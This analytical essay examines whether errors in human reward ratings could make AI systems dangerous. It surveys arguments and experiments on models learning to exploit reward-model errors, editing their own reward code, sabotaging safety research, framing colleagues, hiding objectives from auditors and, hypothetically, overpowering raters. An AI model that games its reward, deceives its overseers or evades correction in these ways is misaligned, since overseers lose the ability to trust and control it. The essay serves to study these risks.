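The best-known statement of the severe view is item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list by Yudkowsky of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. He wrote that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A system that learns their ratings perfectly also learns these errors, because the best prediction of a rater's answers includes the wrong ones. Yudkowsky concluded that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised whatever earns human rewards would kill the people giving them.

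That last step is abrupt, but item 18 helps explain it. A system can get a high rating by doing well, but also by deceiving the rater, corrupting them, or replacing them with something that always approves. A system whose only goal is a high rating has no reason to prefer the first method, and for a powerful system the last might be the most reliable.

In item 20, Yudkowsky argues that even if training on ratings worked perfectly, the result would still not be safe. The claim is conditional, and he doesn't expect such training to produce a system whose objective is high ratings. In item 16 he argues that training hard on an exact objective doesn't put that objective inside the system. His example is human evolution, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. Item 20 therefore doesn't predict how a chat model will behave.

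Yudkowsky also sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. The fact that a reward can be useful without matching human values exactly therefore does not rebut his argument.

Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, was puzzled by item 20 and asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth to explain it. Their 2023 conversation was published as *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. Tyre understood that a reward model fitted to biased ratings would be wrong in places and that people would lose something as a result, but he couldn't see why slight errors in a predictable direction would be lethal.

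Wentworth thought the word "bias" was misleading because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. He said that in many situations ratings are nowhere near what people want, and he saw small-scale examples of this already in ordinary life. The happiness people report during an activity matches poorly with what they expected to feel and what they later remember feeling. After a day at a theme park, Wentworth might remember the queues as 30% of the experience when they took up 95% of the time. He compared mild optimisation for such ratings to the modern economy, which has made most people visibly well off but often not very happy. He didn't claim that such mild optimisation leads to extinction.

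The more dangerous problem in Wentworth's argument is what training teaches a system to pursue. He imagined a capable AI that plans using internal concepts, including one of human happiness and one of the process that produces ratings. Whenever the two lead to different actions during training, the AI gets more reward by following the ratings, so training favours that concept as its goal. After release, the AI may be much more powerful, and it pursues the same goal with far more effort. It might stage pleasant scenes wherever a rater would look, lock the raters into suits that press the thumbs-up button for them, or fill the ratings database with approvals.

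Wentworth pointed out that he expects training to produce a system whose goal is high ratings, while Yudkowsky expects one with an alien goal. Citing both in support of the same prediction combines two theories of what training does.

### Goodhart's law and unfamiliar cases

Wentworth said that Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is about generalisation rather than approximation. On his view, optimising an approximate measure does not ruin the result if the measure is approximately right everywhere. Many people instead take the law to mean that optimising any imperfect measure eventually does.

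A short calculation supports him. Let U(x) be the true value of a response x and R(x) its score, and suppose the score is never wrong by more than ε. If x* is the truly best response and x̂ is the one with the highest score, then

U(x̂) ≥ R(x̂) − ε ≥ R(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one uses the fact that x̂ has the highest score. So choosing by score loses at most 2ε, however hard anyone optimises. If scores are never off by more than half a point, the loss is at most 1 point.

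Now suppose the same limit holds except for one response in a million, which is worthless but scores 50 points too high. A developer who checks 1,000 responses at random has a 0.1% chance of seeing it. Best-of-N selection with N set to one million would return it about 63% of the time, assuming no other score comes close. The average error is tiny in both cases, but the outcome depends on whether optimisation can reach a large error.

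Tyre had a counterexample from his own life. At 20, he set out to read as many pages a day as possible, and he drifted towards light books that were quick to read. This looked to him like a crude measure failing in familiar circumstances. But the page count was probably a decent guide among the books he had been reading before, and it failed on the ones he switched to because of the target. "Unfamiliar", in Wentworth's sense, can include ordinary options that people had little reason to choose before the measure became a target.

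By this account, the half-point lean towards agreement in the earlier worked examples is a bounded error. Training can spread it to almost every answer, but it can't make any answer much worse than the best one on the raters' scale. The severe view depends on larger errors in situations that no rater has scored.

Not everyone accepts that such errors must dominate. One commenter on the dialogue had proved theorems about a measure R = V + X, where V is true value and X is error. If V and X are independent and extreme values of V are more common than extreme values of X, selecting ever harder for R increases V without limit. Another commenter objected that errors in a misspecified objective aren't independent of true value. For instance, raters tend to prefer flattery to honesty when the honest answer is unwelcome. The first commenter agreed that independence was an extremely strong assumption,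 but thought it natural to treat ways of tricking an overseer as a separate term. The theorems show that error doesn't always lead to catastrophe, but they don't show which kind of error raters make.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) take the pessimistic side in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can fully translate what people want into a formal objective, and that trained models never satisfy their objective exactly. In their view, some gap between what people want and what a model does is therefore certain, and nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation will turn it from harmless to disastrous. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Without one, they expect an eventual and irreversible loss of control.

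They are right that the turning point is hard to find. Gao and colleagues could locate it only with a gold model, which a developer who relies on human raters doesn't have. This means a developer can't rule out a collapse, but it isn't a reason to expect one, so the conclusion needs more support. Also, if trained models never fully satisfy their objectives, they never fully exploit the flaws in those objectives either.

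### The milder view

Tyre's main reason for doubt was that raters reward a mixture of looking good and being good, so the system's motives should end up including some concern for actually being good. That concern should count against plans as ruthless as imprisoning the raters. Raters would also rate any such plan very poorly if they saw it in a simulation.

Wentworth answered that a sufficiently aware system would treat simulation and the real world differently. It would not trap simulated people, because the real raters outside would give it a bad rating, but it would trap the real raters, because that would get it a good one. The same goal would produce both decisions, without the system ever having to plan a deception during training.

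Tyre replied that a young system wouldn't yet understand the rating process. It might first learn that stabbing, shooting and freezing people are all bad, and infer from these that harming anyone's body is bad. He noticed that this would work only if the system generalised by just the right amount. A system that generalises too little might learn not to stab people with pine-handled knives but think birch-handled ones are allowed. One that generalises too far concludes that the aim of all these lessons is to please the raters. Tyre ended up accepting Wentworth's argument as a good guess, but cautioned that GPT-4 had already surprised him and that later systems probably would too.

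The AI researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic objection in 2022, arguing that reward shapes a system without becoming its goal. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led up to it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later discover that the button causes these changes, but this gives it no motive to seize the button, because its habits are about rubbish. Pressing the button itself would turn it into a machine that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so its existing motives weigh against doing so. Turner thinks most people avoid addictive drugs for a similar reason, even though they know how rewarding the drugs would be.

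If Turner is right, the conditional in item 20 may be true but never apply, because nothing will maximise the ratings. He also thinks it is a mistake to look for a reward that would be safe to maximise, and that developers should instead ask which habits each reward strengthens. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs gives it a treat for lifting its front paws, because this is a step towards standing.

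The argument has limits, some of which Turner has pointed out. It covers policy-gradient methods, which RLHF usually uses, but not systems that choose actions by searching for whatever will score highest. In 2022 he also assumed that a system would know nothing about reward early in its training. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training may strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a model that reliably chooses a high reward over a finished task when it can have only one.

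Turner's argument bears on how bad the consequences could get, and much less on whether ratings train the wrong behavior. If raters prefer confident falsehoods, training on their ratings makes the model more likely to produce them, whether or not it cares about ratings.

The record of repairs also supports the milder view. No developer has had to overcome resistance from a chat model in order to retrain it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, and its own later comparisons show less misreporting from newer models.

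### The severe argument in steps

For rating errors to lead to catastrophe, five things have to be true.

1. Ratings diverge badly from what people want in some situations.
2. Training reaches those situations, or teaches something that carries over to them.
3. The model comes to track approval and not the thing people meant to approve of.
4. It is capable enough to do great harm by acting on this.
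5. Nobody corrects it in time.

Multiplying the probabilities of these steps as if they were independent can understate the overall probability. Five independent steps at 50% each give about 3%. But greater capability probably makes the last three more likely together, since a model that predicts its raters better can also act more effectively and hide more. If those three all hold or all fail together, the same 50% figures give 12.5%.

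### Do ratings go badly wrong, and does training get there?

Ratings sometimes go badly wrong, as when Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded encouragement to take drugs. One cause is that people reward what they believe will work. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix people's ultimate goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. Someone who wants to be healthy might give top ratings to advice about a fashionable diet, and a system trained on those ratings would keep recommending the diet to people it harms.

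A commenter on the dialogue suggested a case with larger stakes. If asked how much should be spent, at most, to save one child from leukaemia, most people would refuse to set a limit. They don't act on that answer, but a powerful system that did would take resources from everything else.

Nobody has ratings of a catastrophe, so the claim about extreme cases rests on argument, but it seems plausible. Any judge who sees only part of what happened can approve of something terrible, and in the worst outcomes Wentworth describes, the visible part looks excellent.

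The second step is weaker if it means that training reaches these extreme cases, because the starting model may never produce them for training to strengthen. Turner makes a related point about the theorems that guarantee reinforcement learning finds the most rewarding behaviour. Those theorems assume that the learner tries everything, but a real robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

Yudkowsky agrees that training stays away from the worst cases, which is part of his worry. In item 10 of the MIRI list, he argues that developers can't let a dangerous system kill its operators and then penalise it. All the training has to happen in safe conditions, and good behaviour has to carry over to dangerous conditions where no rater has scored it. The two sides mostly agree about which situations training covers but disagree about what the model learns from it, so the third step is the most important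 one to test.

### Do models come to track approval?

A model trained to answer in ways that raters like might have learned a list of habits, or it might have learned to do whatever it predicts the scorer will like. Given information about a new preference that nobody has rewarded, only the second kind of model will start catering to it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic set out to build the second kind. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate and penalising advice to see a doctor. They then trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake articles, memos and research summaries that presented these errors as real. Finally, they rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them.

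The model began to exploit the other five far more often than before, although no reward had encouraged this. It also exploited errors that it had only just read about. When a news article in the prompt reported that reward models give higher scores to answers containing blocks of computer code, the model would put an unnecessary block into an answer about solar panels. Articles about the preferences of other groups, such as mathematicians, had less effect, so the model wasn't just following any preference it read about. Without the fake documents, the same rewards produced much less of this behaviour.

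This comes close to planting known mistakes in a set of ratings and seeing whether they spread. The important difference is that the model learned from the documents what its scorer rewarded. A model trained on real ratings would have to infer most of that itself, though its training data probably includes some of the published research on raters' biases. The reward also came from a simulation of a biased reward model, not from human ratings. Marks and colleagues showed that a model can learn to track approval in general, but not how often one would do so without this much help.

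*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B. When the model was trained on pairs of high- and low-scoring responses, the habit again spread to the five errors held out of training. It did not spread after supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone. The general habit therefore depends on the training method as well as on what the model knows, and most preference training uses comparisons between better and worse responses.

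An older Anthropic experiment, "Sycophancy to Subterfuge" (2024), tested whether learning minor forms of gaming leads a model to more serious ones. Researchers trained a model on a series of tasks deliberately designed to be gameable, beginning with flattery, then gave it a chance to edit the code that computed its own reward. It edited that code in fewer than one in 500 of about 33,000 trials. The exploited rewards didn't come from human raters. The result has supported both sides. Some readers were struck that the model tampered at all without being trained to, while Turner counts the rarity of tampering as evidence for his view.

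A larger effect appeared in 2025, when Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied cheating on programming tasks. They trained a model on coding tasks that the company uses for its own models, but they chose tasks that allowed cheating and used documents or instructions to teach the model how to cheat. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in settings unrelated to passing tests. When given the chance to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Automatic tests provided the reward, so the flaw was in the tests rather than in human judgment.

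In March 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published a replication using open models. They used programming problems with three loopholes left open, one of which let a program quit before any test could fail. All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the loopholes, even though the prompt also asked the models not to use them. When the models had only read about the loopholes in training documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

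The spread to other misconduct was uneven. The Olmo models that had learned to cheat from documents misbehaved in 6–13% of cases on average across several tests. Most of this misconduct came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague and did so in 15% to 65% of cases. The rate never rose above 15% on the other tests. Two of the four models already behaved worse after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning, so cheating can't explain all of the misconduct. In further runs that combined documents with prompts, the largest model behaved better after training than before.

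In none of these experiments did the exploited reward come from human raters, and the researchers built all of them to bring the effect out, so they are evidence about what can happen. They also measure different things. Turner distinguishes finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing code to fool a test, from wanting the score for its own sake, and he says that nearly all the cheating seen so far is of the first kind. A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which kind it is, because "to get a high reward, I should do this" may be a loose way of saying "to do this well".

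The severe argument may not depend much on whether a model's goal is the score itself. A general habit of doing whatever passes inspection would be enough, and Marks and colleagues produced something like that habit. The third step is therefore possible, and easier to bring about than Turner expected in 2022. It is still an open question whether ordinary human ratings bring it about.

### Could a model do great harm by acting on it?

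"The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective" (first released in 2022), by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, gives the main reason to expect the problem to become more serious as models become more capable. When a weak model games its reward, it does so clumsily and people catch it. A model that understands its own situation can predict which offences its supervisors would notice, so penalties teach it to avoid only those. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann also expect capable models to learn broad goals that carry over to new situations, and many such goals are easier to achieve with more power and less supervision. Good behaviour from weaker models would then be a poor guide to how more capable ones will behave.

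Two 2026 essays by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, take a position between the two camps. *Fitness-Seekers* extends the worry about models that want reward to any model whose motives centre on doing well in training and evaluation. Some might want a high score on the current task. Others might want to be the model the company chooses to deploy, and would give up some reward to be chosen.

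Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* explains why such models would be safer than the classic schemer, an AI that behaves well only until it can seize control for some long-term purpose. A model that seeks a high score is easy to satisfy because its developers can give it one, whereas Bostrom's machine always has a use for more paperclips. It also has little loyalty to other copies of itself, and would report their misconduct if doing so raised its score. If a task is short, no plan to take over the world could raise its score before the scoring ends.

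The essay still describes routes to disaster, and the most immediate one doesn't require AI to rebel. Companies increasingly hand research to AI, including research on making AI safe. A model that makes an effort only where someone will check produces work that looks thorough but isn't, which Redwood Research compares to a Potemkin village. Companies that relied on this work would repeat the hurried rater's mistake on a much larger scale. Research on making AI more capable would suffer less because experiments quickly show what works, so safety research could fall behind even while every report looked fine.

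The other routes need more capable models. A single copy with a larger ambition might spread it to others through shared notes. An outsider, or another AI, might offer a model the high score it wants in exchange for help. And a model able to overpower people might do so to secure its reward, since people could always change their minds. The essay describes itself as speculative, and the last route in particular assumes that a model with small wants would take such a drastic step to protect them. Its author is somewhat sceptical of this but still considers sufficiently superhuman models of this kind very dangerous.

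The fourth step doesn't depend entirely on superhuman power, because a model that helps design its successors could do serious harm through carelessness that nobody checks. The more dramatic versions of this step do require such power, and no current experiment can test them.

### Would anyone correct it in time?

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could find the habit they had trained into their model. They first trained the model to hide the habit under questioning, then gave it to four teams who knew nothing about how it was made. The three teams that could search the training data all found the cause, after 1.5 to 31 hours of work in total. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed after more than 70 hours.

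The fake documents stated the model's secret outright, so finding one nearly solved the puzzle for the three successful teams. Real auditors may lack that advantage, because if a model picked up the same habit gradually from millions of ratings, no document would give it away. Models can also be trained to hide better. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained their version more heavily to withstand questioning, its confessions fell almost to zero, even under methods that had worked on the original. They found a pattern in the model's internal activity that appeared whenever it exploited one of the errors, but they didn't test whether an auditor who knew nothing about the model would have recognised what the pattern meant.

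Redwood Research expects developers to notice that something is wrong with most models of this kind, at least early on. A model that pursues only its current score has no reason to wait and may cheat openly. One proposed test uses this by honestly offering a model control over its own reward in a sealed environment and watching what it does.

Penalising the cheating that developers can see may remove the habit, or it may leave a model that cheats only where nobody looks. Redwood Research warns that repeated corrections could favour models that seek deployment, which are harder to catch than models that seek a high score on the current task. Developers can instead tell the model during training that cheating is allowed on these tasks, so that it doesn't come to see itself as breaking the rules. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that this largely stopped the cheating from spreading to other misconduct.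 The UK replication had less clear results, and the version that asked the model to cheat produced the highest average rate of misconduct.

Yudkowsky defends the fifth step by arguing that correction works only while failures are survivable. In items 3 and 12 of his list, he argues that some problems will first appear, or reappear after an early fix, in systems so powerful that the first failure would not be survivable. The repair of GPT-4o is little evidence about that situation, since users could see the fault and OpenAI still had the old version. But his argument also requires that weaker systems give no warning that people could use, and here the evidence favours the milder view. People have seen models flatter users and cheat on tests for years, and researchers have learned to produce these failures deliberately to study them.

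A warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Redwood Research describes a triple bind that a company could face with a much more capable model: release a model that visibly games its tests, train against the visible signs and risk hiding the problem, or fall behind its competitors. A company that isn't racing anyone could also stop and find out what went wrong.
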